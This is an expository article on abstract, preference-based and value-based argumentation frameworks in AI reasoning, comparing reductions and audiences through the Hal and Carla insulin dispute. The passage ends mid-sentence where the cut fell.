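# Preference-based argumentation frameworks and whether they can replace explicit values in AI reasoning

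## Arguments, attacks and the case of Hal and Carla

An argumentation framework is a formal model of a dispute, consisting of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Researchers in artificial intelligence use such frameworks to work out which arguments a reasoner can accept together. A preference-based argumentation framework also ranks the arguments by strength, so that a weak argument's attack on a strong one can fail, but it includes no reason for the ranking. A value-based framework supplies one by labelling each argument with a value it promotes, such as life or property, and deriving the ranking of the arguments from a ranking of the values. Anyone building a machine that has to reason about what to do therefore has to decide whether it needs to know the values or only which arguments outrank which.

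Both kinds of framework extend a model that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung's model has no notion of strength. A dispute about insulin, with four arguments, shows why people wanted to add one.

### Dung's framework

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, wanted to formalise the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war quarrel over who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker blames the second's government because it refuses to recognise the first's. The second replies that the first's government does the same. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins, because the last remark is unanswered and defeats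 the only reply to the opening charge.

Dung turns this into mathematics by ignoring the content of the arguments. Each argument becomes a point, and each attack becomes an arrow from one point to another. The rest of the theory follows from a few definitions.

- An argumentation framework is a pair (Args, →), where Args is a set of arguments and → ⊆ Args × Args. X → Y means that X attacks Y.
- A set S is conflict-free if no member attacks a member: there are no X, Y ∈ S with X → Y.
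- S defends X if S strikes back at everything that attacks X: for every Y with Y → X there is some Z ∈ S with Z → Y. Write F(S) = {X ∈ Args : S defends X} for the set of all arguments that S defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends: the least S with S = F(S).
- A preferred extension is a largest set that is free of conflict and defends its members: a conflict-free S with S ⊆ F(S), such that no bigger set containing S has both properties.

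The grounded extension of a finite framework is easy to compute by hand, by applying F repeatedly from the empty set until a round adds nothing new. The first round yields the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later round adds the arguments that the current set defends. In the quarrel about negotiations, the first round yields the remark about terrorism, the second adds the opening charge, and the third adds nothing.

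Grounded and preferred extensions can differ when arguments attack each other in a cycle. Dung illustrates this with a stock puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican (so presumably not a pacifist) and also a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist). Each of these two arguments attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from. But there are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, since each argument defends itself by attacking the other. The grounded extension is thus the cautious option, and every framework has exactly one, while it may have several preferred extensions. "Preferred" here means maximal and does not refer to preferences over arguments.

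Dung also proved that if no sequence of attackers goes on forever, the framework has only one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension. In a finite framework, this condition means that the attacks form no cycles. The insulin dispute meets it, so the choice between the two rules does not affect what follows.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The case comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman's book *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). Christie (2006) retells it in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he lapses into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out. Hal gets in, makes sure he is leaving Carla enough for her own daily dose, and takes what he needs to survive. Because Carla still has her daily dose, the dispute sets only her property, not her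 life, against Hal's life.

Coleman's case simplifies an earlier one by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture. Both philosophers hold that the taker acted rightly but still owes compensation. They reconcile these claims by distinguishing infringing a right from violating it. Hal infringes Carla's right by taking something she had a right to keep, but he violates it only if he acts wrongly, as he would by not compensating her.

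Christie, a law professor at Duke University, objects to the condition about payment: "What if Hal is penniless? What if Carla is a billionaire?" A moral duty to pay the market price regardless of the two people's circumstances seems to Christie a lawyer's idea of morality.

The version that became a standard example in the study of argumentation is the work of Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. It reduces the exchange to four arguments:

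- A: Hal is justified, because a person may use the property of others to save their own life.
- B: It is wrong to infringe the property rights of another.
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- D: Nobody should die for being poor, so compensation cannot be a requirement.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C, which gives a chain:

```
D → C → B → A
```

This is a simplification, and a rough one in places. Coleman would say that Hal still infringes Carla's right if he compensates her, but does not *violate* it. D attacks C only if C is read as a demand that Hal pay. If C merely states what follows if he pays, the two are compatible. Bench-Capon presents D as Christie's way of freeing Hal from the duty to compensate while still defending A, but Christie's 2006 article gives Hal much less support. In it, Christie doubts that Hal has any moral right to take the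 insulin, and argues that Carla, had she been at home, could lawfully have refused him and used some force to protect it.

The example still serves its purpose. Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute agree on what the arguments are and which ones attack which others. The remaining question is how to reach a verdict from them.

### The plain verdict

In Coleman's version of the dispute, which leaves out D, nothing attacks C, so C is in. C attacks B, so B is out. B is the only attacker of A, so C defends A, and A is in. Here Dung's definitions give a sensible answer, and the same one Coleman reached, that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it.

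Now add D and run the procedure again:

```
F(∅)      = {D}
F({D})    = {D, B}
F({D, B}) = {D, B}
```

Only D has no attackers, so the first round yields D alone. The second round adds B, because its only attacker is C, which D attacks. The third round adds nothing, because only C could defend A against B, and D attacks C. The grounded extension is therefore {D, B}, and because the chain has no cycles, it is also the only preferred extension. C and A are both excluded, and A has become what Bench-Capon calls indefensible.

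Someone added D to help Hal, by arguing that poverty should not cost him his life, yet adding it leads to the strange verdict that he was wrong to save his life. A reader who accepts the verdict has to hold both that nobody should die for being poor and that Carla's property rights decide the case against a dying man.

The trouble arises because an attack in Dung's framework succeeds whenever the attacker is in, whatever is at stake on either side. In a simple chain, only an argument's position counts. The unattacked argument at the end is in, the next is out, and the verdicts keep alternating from there. Adding an attacker at that end reverses them all. Christie mentions a case from the literature on German law in which someone seizes another person's raincoat to save a suede coat from a sudden storm. A four-argument chain about the raincoat has the same structure as the one about the insulin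 and gets the same verdict, although the person who took the raincoat stood to lose a coat and Hal stood to lose his life.

Disputes about facts can often be settled without asking which argument is more important. Suppose a witness places a suspect at the scene, someone objects that the witness was drunk, and a blood test then shows that the witness was sober. The objection fails and the testimony stands again. Choices about what to do are different, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, explain why using the philosopher John Searle's idea of "direction of fit". Beliefs have to fit the world, but people deciding how to act try to make the world fit what they want, and two people can want different things without either being mistaken.

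In their example, Trevor and Katie are travelling to a conference in Paris. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quicker, and Katie for the train because it is more pleasant. The proposals conflict, but neither traveller can deny the other's point. Even if they take the train, the plane was still quicker, and that was still a reason to fly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give a plainer case in *Value-based Argumentation*. If Sarah buys a new car she cannot afford her holiday, but if she prefers the holiday she can ignore this and keep the old car. The argument for the new car is a good one, but it does not overturn the argument it attacks, which is the one for the holiday.

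Perhaps Bench-Capon should have drawn an arrow from A to B as well, since the need to save a life is surely an objection to a strict rule about property. With that extra arrow, D is still in and C is still out, but A and B attack each other, as the two arguments about Nixon do. The grounded extension shrinks to {D}, and there are two preferred extensions, {D, A} and {D, B}. That is better than condemning Hal outright, but the framework gives someone who has to decide no reason to favour either preferred extension.

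Another repair is to delete the arrow from B to A, so that A is accepted along with B and D. But Carla's property rights are an objection to what Hal did, and the only reason to leave it out is that his life matters more. Whoever deletes the arrow has ranked the two considerations without saying so. It seems more honest to keep the attack and state the ranking that makes it fail. This requires a distinction that Dung's model lacks, between an attack, which is a conflict directed from one argument to another, and a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds once the arguments' strengths are considered.

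### Orders, preferences and values

To state a ranking precisely, write X ⪰ Y for "X is at least as strong as Y". The usual minimum requirement is that ⪰ be a preorder, meaning that it is reflexive (X ⪰ X for every X) and transitive (if X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z, then X ⪰ Z). Any two arguments X and Y then stand in one of these relations:

- strict preference, X ≻ Y, when X ⪰ Y but not Y ⪰ X (or the same with X and Y swapped);
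- a tie, X ∼ Y, when both X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ X;
- incomparability, when neither holds.

Strict preference is transitive because ⪰ is. It is also irreflexive (nothing is stronger than itself) and asymmetric (if X ≻ Y then not Y ≻ X). Bench-Capon requires preferences between values to have the same properties.

When two arguments tie or are incomparable, neither is strictly stronger. A tie is a judgement that they are equally strong, whereas incomparability may mean only that nobody has made a judgement. The difference matters when a third argument is involved. Suppose that A ≻ B. If A and D tie, then D ≻ B, because D is as strong as A. If A and D are incomparable, D may be stronger than B or incomparable to it. B cannot be at least as strong as D, because A would then be stronger than D.

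Bench-Capon and Atkinson define values as fundamental social or personal goods that are desirable in themselves. Their model case is the liberty, equality and fraternity of the French Revolution. They warn against confusing a value with a number that measures how strong, certain or probable an argument is. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon also insist that a value is a description such as "life" or "happiness", not a quantity.

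A value is also different from a goal. Trevor and Katie share the goal of being in Paris for the conference, but they disagree about how to travel because one way promotes speed and the other promotes comfort, which are both values. In the scheme Bench-Capon and Atkinson use, an action brings about new circumstances, these realise a goal, and the value is the reason for wanting that goal.

A preference, by contrast, ranks one thing above another without giving a reason. A value such as life supplies a reason but no ranking, so someone can care about both life and property, as most people do, without having decided what to do when they conflict. Preferences are therefore still needed once the values are named, but they now rank the values instead of the arguments that promote them. The statement that life outranks property is itself such a preference, and it still has no stated reason.

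There are two ways to add what Dung's framework lacks. One is to rank the arguments directly, for instance by putting A and D level and both above B and C. The other is to label A and D with life and B and C with property, rank life above property, and derive the order of the arguments from their labels. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, the 2002 paper in which Bench-Capon introduced the second method, describes it as restoring an element that standard frameworks had abstracted away, so that a choice between equally tenable positions can have a rational basis. For Hal and Carla, both methods produce the same order over the four arguments, but only the second gives a machine the information that A concerns a life and B concerns property.

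## How a preference order decides which attacks succeed

Ranking the arguments directly is the older of the two methods. Two computer scientists in Toulouse, Amgoud and Cayrol (1998), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation*, define a preference-based argumentation framework (PAF) as a triple (Args, →, ⪰). The first two parts are Dung's framework, and ⪰ is a preorder over the arguments. An attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker, and otherwise it succeeds. With X ⇒ Y for "X defeats Y", the rule is:

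```
X ⇒ Y   if and only if   X → Y and not Y ≻ X
```

Dung's definitions then apply with ⇒ in place of →. (Amgoud and Cayrol swap the terms, using "defeat" for → and "attack" for ⇒.) An attack fails only if its target is strictly preferred to the attacker, so it succeeds if the two arguments tie or nobody has compared them. With no preferences, every attack succeeds and the PAF gives the same results as Dung's framework.

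An argument in a PAF can be accepted either because it is stronger than its attackers or because other arguments defend it. An earlier system by Amgoud and Cayrol considered only strength, which was too strict. In a chain X → Y → Z with X ≻ Y ≻ Z, that system rejected Z because it is weaker than its attacker Y, even though X defeats Y. Under the 1998 rule, X and Z are accepted and Y is rejected.

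The order in their paper ranks arguments by certainty, with each argument only as strong as the least reliable statement it relies on. But the definition allows an order from any source, including one that ranks arguments by how much is at stake.

### The lost conflict

The rule has a fault, shown in one of the paper's own examples, in that it can make a reasoner accept arguments that attack each other. When the order in the earlier chain X → Y → Z is reversed to Z ≻ Y ≻ X, each attack comes from the weaker argument, so both fail and the reasoner accepts all three. Amgoud and Cayrol call this set conflict-free, which is true if only defeats count as conflicts, but X still attacks Y and Y still attacks Z.

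*Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2014) gives the example of a dialogue between an expert and a three-year-old child. The expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it. The child says that Stradivari did not make it, which attacks the expert's argument by denying its premise. Without a preference order, the child's argument defeats the expert's, so it makes sense to rank the expert's argument higher, which makes the attack fail. But the expert's argument is about the price and doesn't attack the child's, so nothing defeats the child's argument either. The reasoner therefore accepts both that the violin is expensive because Stradivari made it and that he did not make it.

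Amgoud and Vesic call an attack *critical* when its target is strictly stronger than the attacking argument. Deleting a critical attack protects the stronger argument, as intended, but also deletes the only record that the two arguments are incompatible.

The result can be a contradiction. *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks* (2011), also by Amgoud and Vesic, gives an example with three statements in propositional logic that cannot all be true. In everyday terms, suppose someone tells a machine that it rained, that the street is dry, and that rain makes the street wet. Any two of these statements yield an argument against the third, so there are six arguments, three that each consist of a single statement and three that each combine two. An argument that combines two statements attacks every argument that relies on the statement it denies. Without a preference order,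 there are three preferred extensions, each built on a consistent pair of statements.

Now suppose the machine ranks the report of rain above everything else. One two-step argument is that it did not rain, because the street is dry and rain would have made it wet. Its attack on the report of rain is critical and fails. The argument survives because its only attackers are the other two-step arguments, which both rely on the rain, and it attacks them in return. One preferred extension therefore contains both the report that it rained and the argument that it did not.

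The fault cannot arise if every attack is mutual, because the stronger argument then still attacks the weaker one. The computer scientist Souhila Kaci has argued that conflict is always mutual, and that a one-way arrow in Dung's framework already combines a mutual conflict with a preference for the attacker. Amgoud and Vesic reject this view, citing a proof that mutual attacks lead to inconsistency when three or more statements conflict only when taken together. If the attacks in the rain example were mutual, each bare statement would also attack the argument against it. The machine could then accept that it rained, that the street is dry and that rain makes the street wet. At least for arguments built in this way, some attacks must be one-way.

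### Four ways to turn attacks into defeats

A reduction is a rule that turns attacks and a preference order into defeats. When an attack is critical, meaning that the order ranks its target above its attacker, Amgoud and Cayrol's reduction drops it, whereas Amgoud and Vesic's reverses it. The rationale for reversing is that an attack indicates both that the two arguments are incompatible and that the attacker prevails. A preference for the target overrides the attacker's advantage but is no reason to treat the arguments as compatible.

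Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* (2018), added two more reductions. One drops a critical attack only if the target attacks back, and otherwise lets it succeed. The other keeps a one-way critical attack and adds its reverse. Under each reduction, X ⇒ Y holds if and only if the condition beside its name is true:

```
drop:              (X → Y and not Y ≻ X)

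reverse:           (X → Y and not Y ≻ X)
                   or (Y → X and not X → Y and X ≻ Y)

drop only mutual:  (X → Y and not Y ≻ X)
                   or (X → Y and not Y → X)

keep and add:      (X → Y and not Y ≻ X)
                   or (Y → X and not X → Y and X ≻ Y)
                   or (X → Y and not Y → X)
```

All four let every non-critical attack succeed, and if X and Y attack each other and Y is stronger, all four let only Y's attack succeed. They differ only when a critical attack is one-way, as in the violin case. Dropping the attack leaves both arguments undefeated, and reversing it makes the expert's argument defeat the child's. Dropping critical attacks only when they are mutual lets the child's argument defeat the expert's, because the expert's argument does not attack back. Keeping the attack and adding its reverse makes the two arguments defeat each other, so the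 grounded extension is empty and each speaker's argument forms its own preferred extension.

Reversing looks best on this example, but Kaci and colleagues object to it with another. A parent won't let a child watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes, and the child replies that the school has cancelled them. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversing the child's attack makes the parent's argument defeat the reply, though the parent has said nothing about whether the classes are still on. Kaci and colleagues think the parent needs a further argument. Dropping only mutual attacks gives that result, since the child's reply stands until somebody answers it.

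But the violin case and the television case are the same PAF. Each has two arguments and one attack, and the attacked argument is the stronger one. A reduction depends only on the attacks and the order, so no reduction can yield both the expert's conclusion about the violin and the child's about the classes. Probably the best reply is that the order is wrong in the television case, because the child may well know better than the parent whether the school has cancelled the classes. But then whoever draws up the order must already have judged who is right about what. Kaci and colleagues make a similar concession when they remark that counterexamples to any kind of representation are easy to find, and that one sometimes has to rephrase an example to get the desired conclusion.

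Some researchers conclude that preferences should not be studied at this level of abstraction. Modgil and Prakken, in *Resolutions in Structured Argumentation* (2012), use ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments out of premises and rules of inference. Some attacks in ASPIC+ succeed regardless of preferences, such as an attack showing that a rule of inference does not apply in a given case. Someone who knows only which arguments attack which, and how the arguments are ranked, cannot tell which attacks are of this kind.

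Under reversing, if the order is strict between every two arguments and no argument attacks itself, every defeat runs from a stronger argument to a weaker one, however good an objection the weaker one is. Defeats therefore cannot form a cycle. By Dung's result, a finite framework of this kind has a single preferred extension, which is also the grounded one. Amgoud and Vesic prove the corresponding result for their frameworks and show that a computer can find the extension in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of arguments. A person can find it by going down the ranking and accepting each argument unless it conflicts with one already accepted. This procedure uses only which arguments conflict, so the original direction of the attacks doesn't affect the result.

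Dropping is still the most common choice, according to Bernreiter, Dvořák and colleagues in *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation under a Claim-Centric View* (2024), and ASPIC+ uses it. ABA+, a system that builds arguments from assumptions, reverses attacks instead. For frameworks in which several arguments can support the same conclusion, Bernreiter, Dvořák and colleagues found that checking whether a set of conclusions is acceptable is harder under dropping than under the other three reductions. For most rules of acceptance, it is one level higher in a standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues, in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (2026), describe the same four reductions as the most widely used, though they number them differently from Kaci and colleagues.

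### What each reduction guarantees

Each reduction gives awkward results in some examples, so Kaci and colleagues compared the reductions by principles, which are properties one might want any treatment of preferences to have. They began with six principles, and a later handbook chapter, also called *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, has ten.

Kaci and colleagues emphasise the principle of growth most. It requires that if an argument belongs to every extension, it still does after someone adds a preference. They have in mind a system that asks a person for one preference after another. If growth holds, each answer can only add to the arguments the system accepts.

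Dropping only mutual attacks satisfies growth for the grounded extension. Suppose the grounded extension attacks an argument Y, and let X be the member attacking Y that entered the extension earliest. Y cannot attack X, because X would then have needed a still earlier member to defend it by attacking Y. X's attack on Y is therefore one-way, and this reduction never removes one-way attacks. So every defence the grounded extension needs survives any new preference.

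The 2018 paper also wrongly says that ordinary dropping satisfies growth under the grounded extension. The insulin dispute is a counterexample. With no order, the grounded extension is {B, D}. If someone then ranks C above D and leaves everything else unranked, D's attack on C fails, so C is accepted and defeats B, which the reasoner had accepted before.

*Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran, 2022) contains a corrected table for the original six principles, and its journal version covers all ten. The table below gives their results for grounded and preferred extensions, with the two selection principles merged into one row and the two locality principles into another. "Both" means the principle holds for both kinds of extension.

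| Principle | Drop | Reverse | Drop only mutual | Keep and add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-freeness: no extension contains an argument and its attacker | neither | both | both | both |
| Selection: new preferences never create a new extension | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Refinement: each extension after a new preference contains one from before | neither | neither | grounded | neither |
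| Growth: arguments in every extension remain in every extension | neither | neither | grounded | neither |
| Number: new preferences never increase the number of extensions | grounded | grounded | both | grounded |
| Status: ranking X above Y never makes X less acceptable | both | both | both | both |
| Immunity: an argument that outranks all others is in some extension, unless it attacks itself | both | both | neither | preferred |
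| Locality: a preference has no effect unless one of the two arguments attacks the other | both | both | both | both |

The entries in the row for number that read "grounded" mean little, since every framework has exactly one grounded extension.

Dropping fails conflict-freeness, and Kaci and colleagues give an odder example than the violin. Three arguments attack each other in a cycle, X → Y → Z → X. Without a preference order, a reasoner accepts none of them. If Y is ranked above X, X's attack on Y is dropped, so the reasoner accepts Y, which defeats Z. Z was the only attacker of X, so preferring Y to X has led the reasoner to accept X as well, even though X attacks Y.

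Of the properties in the table, reversing attacks fails growth, and dropping only mutual attacks fails immunity. Without immunity, a reasoner may have to reject the strongest argument because a weaker one attacks it and is not attacked in return. Immunity seems more important than growth when the order expresses a moral priority. Someone who ranks saving a life above every other consideration would be surprised if a lesser one prevailed. Growth is mainly convenient for designers of systems that collect preferences one at a time.

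Locality holds throughout, meaning that whether an attack succeeds depends only on how the attacker compares with its target. Amgoud and Vesic defend this with an example about four witnesses. One witness's testimony undermines a second's, and a third witness is more reliable than the first but speaks on a different topic, so the third's reliability should not help the second. For Hal and Carla, only the comparisons of A with B, B with C, and C with D can affect the result.

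### Hal and Carla under one order

Now take the order from the end of the previous section, with the arguments about life above those about property:

```
attacks:   D → C → B → A
order:     A ∼ D ≻ B ∼ C
```

D's attack on C succeeds because D is stronger, and C's attack on B succeeds because the two are tied. B's attack on A is critical and A does not attack B, so this is the only attack that the four reductions treat differently.

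```
drop:              D ⇒ C ⇒ B      A
reverse:           D ⇒ C ⇒ B ⇐ A
drop only mutual:  D ⇒ C ⇒ B ⇒ A
keep and add:      D ⇒ C ⇒ B ⇔ A     (A and B defeat each other)
```

Under dropping, nothing defeats D or A, so both enter in the first round. D then defends B against C, and B enters in the second round. Under reversing, D and A again enter first, but A now defeats B and keeps it out. Dropping only mutual attacks leaves the chain unchanged because it contains none, so the verdict is the same one that made Dung's plain framework look unsuitable for moral disputes. Under keeping and adding, only D enters. D defeats C, but A and B defeat each other, so neither enters.

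| Reduction | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | {A, B, D} | {A, B, D} |
| Reverse | {A, D} | {A, D} |
| Drop only mutual | {B, D} | {B, D} |
| Keep and add | {D} | {A, D} and {B, D} |

Every row has the same arguments, attacks and preference order, but the grounded extensions differ on A and B, containing both, A alone, B alone or neither. All four reductions give the same result on compensation, because they always include D and exclude C. They would also give the same result on A and B in Coleman's original version without D, where every reduction gives {A, C}.

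Bench-Capon uses dropping, so he gets {A, B, D} for someone who ranks life above property. Amgoud and Vesic say that value-based frameworks share the fault they found in PAFs, and this set is an example because B attacks A. But Bench-Capon does not count that attack as a conflict, because he defines a set as conflict-free for a particular person if every attack within it fails by that person's ranking.

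A preference order can also be used to choose among the extensions that remain after a reduction. Amgoud and Vesic argue that a full treatment of preferences needs both the reduction and this choice. Their example is a framework with no critical attacks and two preferred extensions, {a, c} and {b, d}, where a is stronger than b and c is stronger than d. No reduction changes this framework, but {a, c} is clearly the better extension. Under one of their tests, a set S is better than a set T if every argument found only in T is weaker than some argument found only in S.

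This second step decides between A and B. The sets {A, D} and {B, D} differ only in whether they contain A or B, and A is stronger, so {A, D} is selected. Keeping and adding, followed by selection, therefore gives the same answer as reversing. Selection without any reduction would not help Hal, because the original chain has only one preferred extension, {B, D}.

### What Carla is still owed

A reasoner who drops the attack and one who reverses it both accept A, so they agree that Hal may take the insulin. Only the one who drops the attack also accepts B, and so holds that Hal was justified and that infringing someone's property rights is wrong. Whether it makes sense to hold both depends on what B means.

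If B is a final judgement on what Hal did, the reasoner has contradicted itself, because the same act cannot be both justified and wrong, all things considered. On this reading, reversing is the better rule because it rejects B.

But B may instead describe a claim of Carla's that still counts after something more important has outweighed it. In that case, Hal did the right thing but still wronged Carla by doing it. This is close to Coleman's distinction between infringing a right and violating it, except that D rules out payment as a requirement. Hal would therefore have to owe Carla something that a penniless person can give, such as an apology or an explanation. On this reading, B should remain accepted, as it does under dropping but not under reversing. A machine in Hal's position that used reversing would have no accepted argument for apologising.

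The second reading seems closer to how people think about such cases. Most people who took a neighbour's medicine in an emergency would feel they should at least tell the neighbour and apologise, but would not see this as admitting they had acted wrongly. The violin case allows no similar reading, because once the reasoner sides with the expert, the child's statement is simply false and has no remaining force.

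A ≻ B holds on both readings, so the order cannot distinguish them. The attacks cannot either, because those in the violin case have the same form as B's attack on A. A designer could drop critical attacks in moral disputes and reverse them in factual ones. That might work well, but it would rely on the content of the arguments, which is not part of a PAF.

The other two verdicts are harder to defend, though there is something to be said for each. Dropping only mutual attacks condemns Hal even though the order puts life first. A defender could say that a ranking is not an argument, and that anyone who thinks Hal's need answers Carla's claim should say why, for instance by adding an argument E, which attacks B on the grounds that property rights give way when a life is at stake. Then E defeats B and defends A, and the grounded extension becomes {A, D, E}. The verdict now favours Hal and comes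 with a reason, but the order played no part in it, so Dung's plain framework would have given the same result.

Keeping the original attack and adding the reverse one treats the case as a dilemma in which neither claim overrides the other. That might suit claims that nobody can rank, but it is odd here because the order ranks A as stronger. A machine that relied on the grounded extension alone would reach no conclusion about whether Hal was justified.

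These differences all depend on the attack between A and B running one way. If the modeller adds the arrow from A to B that Bench-Capon left out, the attack becomes mutual, and all four reductions remove B's attack, keep A's and give {A, D}. Carla's claim then disappears under dropping too, so whether the machine has grounds for an apology depends on whether the modeller drew that arrow. If Kaci is right that a one-way arrow already contains a preference for the attacker, the original chain already favoured Carla's property over Hal's life, and the order A ≻ B contradicted it.

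## What named values and audiences add

Someone who ranks life above property would put A and D above B and C. Someone with the opposite ranking needs a different order, but a PAF contains only one. Two separate PAFs would show that these people rank the arguments differently, but not that they disagree about life and property. A value-based framework (VAF) records the source of the disagreement and lets a reasoner ask which arguments both people should accept despite it.

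### Perelman's audiences and Searle's rational disagreement

The word "audience" comes from the legal philosopher Chaim Perelman, who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. They held that an argument succeeds only if the people it addresses accept it, so its strength depends partly on who they are. Bench-Capon quotes Perelman's remark that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". They may disagree about which rule applies, which ends matter or what a value means. In court, each side appeals to different values, and the judge must prefer one side's argument and justify that preference to the losing party and the public.

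Bench-Capon's everyday example is income tax, which one person wants to raise to promote equality and another wants to lower to reward enterprise. Each can accept the other's point and still disagree, as Trevor and Katie can when choosing between the plane and the train.

Searle reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing between fitting beliefs to the world and fitting the world to one's wants. In his view, even perfectly rational people with perfect information would disagree about what to do because their values and interests differ. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention that the US Supreme Court decided almost a fifth of its cases by five votes to four between 2000 and 2018. The dissenting judges in such cases publish their reasons, and few people would call them irrational for being outvoted.

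Bench-Capon had practical experience of arguing for an audience. According to *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, 2013), he trained as a philosopher and then joined the British civil service, where he drafted arguments for a minister to choose from in Parliament.

### The definition

A VAF has five parts, (Args, →, V, val, P):

- Args and → are the arguments and attacks of Dung's framework, except that no argument may attack itself.
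- V is a non-empty set of values.
- val is a function that gives each argument exactly one value from V.
- P is a set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values in V.

P can contain every possible ranking or only those of the people involved in a dispute. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) suggests that different rankings may also represent perspectives within one agent.

Each audience gets its own defeats. If ≻ is the audience's ranking of the values, then

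```
X ⇒ Y   if and only if   X → Y and not val(Y) ≻ val(X)
```

This applies the same dropping rule to the arguments' values. An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds, however the audience ranks that value.

Value labels reduce the number of judgements an audience has to make. With two values, one comparison settles every attack, including any raised later. This works because values apply across situations. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) lists this as one of five features of values. This feature distinguishes values from norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular actions or objects.

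The labels also make one judgement constrain another. An audience that lets A withstand B because life outranks property must let D defeat C for the same reason. *From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) measures how restrictive this constraint is. It studies disputes in which the circumstances decide whether an attack succeeds, as when an argument about safety defeats one about cost during an incident but not during routine planning. A program checks whether a pattern of successes and failures could come from one assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking of the values for each situation. This was possible for 55% of random patterns with three arguments and one situation, but for only about 0.003% of those with five arguments and two situations, even though the program could assign any values.

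Sadowski and Chudziak caution that random patterns do not model real disputes, and people who reason from values would presumably produce far more patterns that fit a ranking of values. But the result does make a claim to be applying values testable, because someone whose judgements vary unsystematically from case to case will soon produce a pattern that no ranking explains.

### Two audiences for Hal and Carla

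Label A and D "life" and B and C "property". The attacks are still D → C → B → A.

For an audience that puts life first, B's attack on A fails and the other two succeed, so the audience accepts A, B and D, as before. For an audience that puts property first, D's attack on C fails because C now has the higher value. C defeats B, since both concern property. B would defeat A, but C has already defeated B, so the audience accepts A, C and D.

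| Ranking | Defeats | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | D ⇒ C ⇒ B | {A, B, D} |
| Property above life | C ⇒ B ⇒ A | {A, C, D} |
| None | D ⇒ C ⇒ B ⇒ A | {B, D} |

Both audiences accept A, which Dung's plain framework rejects, but they have different reasons. People who put life first think Hal's need outweighs Carla's claim, and they do not require him to pay. People who put property first let him take the insulin because compensation answers Carla's claim. The two audiences could agree that Hal should take the insulin and still disagree about whether he must pay for it.

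The property-first set contains both C and D, although D is the argument that compensation cannot be a requirement. Dropping failed attacks causes this oddity, and it also left A and B together for the life-first audience. Reversing the failed attacks would instead give {A, D} for the life-first audience and {A, C} for the property-first audience. Both audiences would still accept A, so their agreement on A does not depend on Bench-Capon's choice between dropping and reversing.

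### Arguments that every audience accepts

Bench-Capon sorts arguments by how many audiences accept them:

- An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it.
- It is subjectively acceptable if some audiences accept it and others do not.
- It is indefensible if no audience accepts it.

In the insulin dispute, A and D are objectively acceptable, and B and C are subjectively acceptable. Objectively acceptable arguments are the useful ones for persuasion, because someone defending A doesn't have to find out how the other person ranks life and property, or change that ranking.

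The last row of the table shows a problem with the definition. If an audience with no ranking counts, A is not objectively acceptable, because that audience gets the plain verdict and rejects A. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2005) handles this by distinguishing incomplete rankings from complete ones. A complete ranking, which the paper calls a specific audience, places every value above or below every other. For a person with an incomplete ranking, an argument is objectively acceptable if it survives under every complete ranking compatible with theirs.

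A machine that has not yet ranked life against property could still accept A and D, because it would accept both under either ranking. This seems the right way to treat indecision. If the machine instead let every attack succeed, it would condemn Hal.

The method leaves out a person who has thought about it and considers life and property exactly equal. For that person no attack fails, and the result is {B, D}. So "objectively acceptable" means acceptable whichever value ranks higher, assuming one does. An objectively acceptable argument is not necessarily true, since its status can change when someone adds an argument or changes a label.

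Bench-Capon and colleagues also define two people with different rankings as "at issue" over an argument when one could accept it under at least one way of completing their ranking and the other could not accept it under any way of completing theirs. People can rank the same two values in opposite ways without being at issue over anything that matters to them. For example, the two audiences are not at issue over A.

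### One extension for each audience

A PAF or a plain framework can have several preferred extensions, or only an empty one. Bench-Capon proved that if a VAF has no cycle of attacks in which all the arguments share one value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

The proof is short for an audience with a complete ranking. An attack by an argument with a lower value on one with a higher value fails, so the value never rises along a chain of defeats. A cycle of defeats returns to the value it started from, so the value cannot drop along the cycle either, and all its arguments must share one value. The condition rules out such cycles, so the defeats form no cycles. By Dung's result, the audience has one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension. It contains at least one argument because a finite framework without cycles always has an undefeated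 argument.

The audience's ranking of values has to be complete. If two arguments with different values attack each other and the audience has not compared those values, both attacks succeed and there are two preferred extensions, as in the Nixon diamond.

Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, describe another version of Hal and Carla that shows the theorem at work. Three of its arguments form a cycle:

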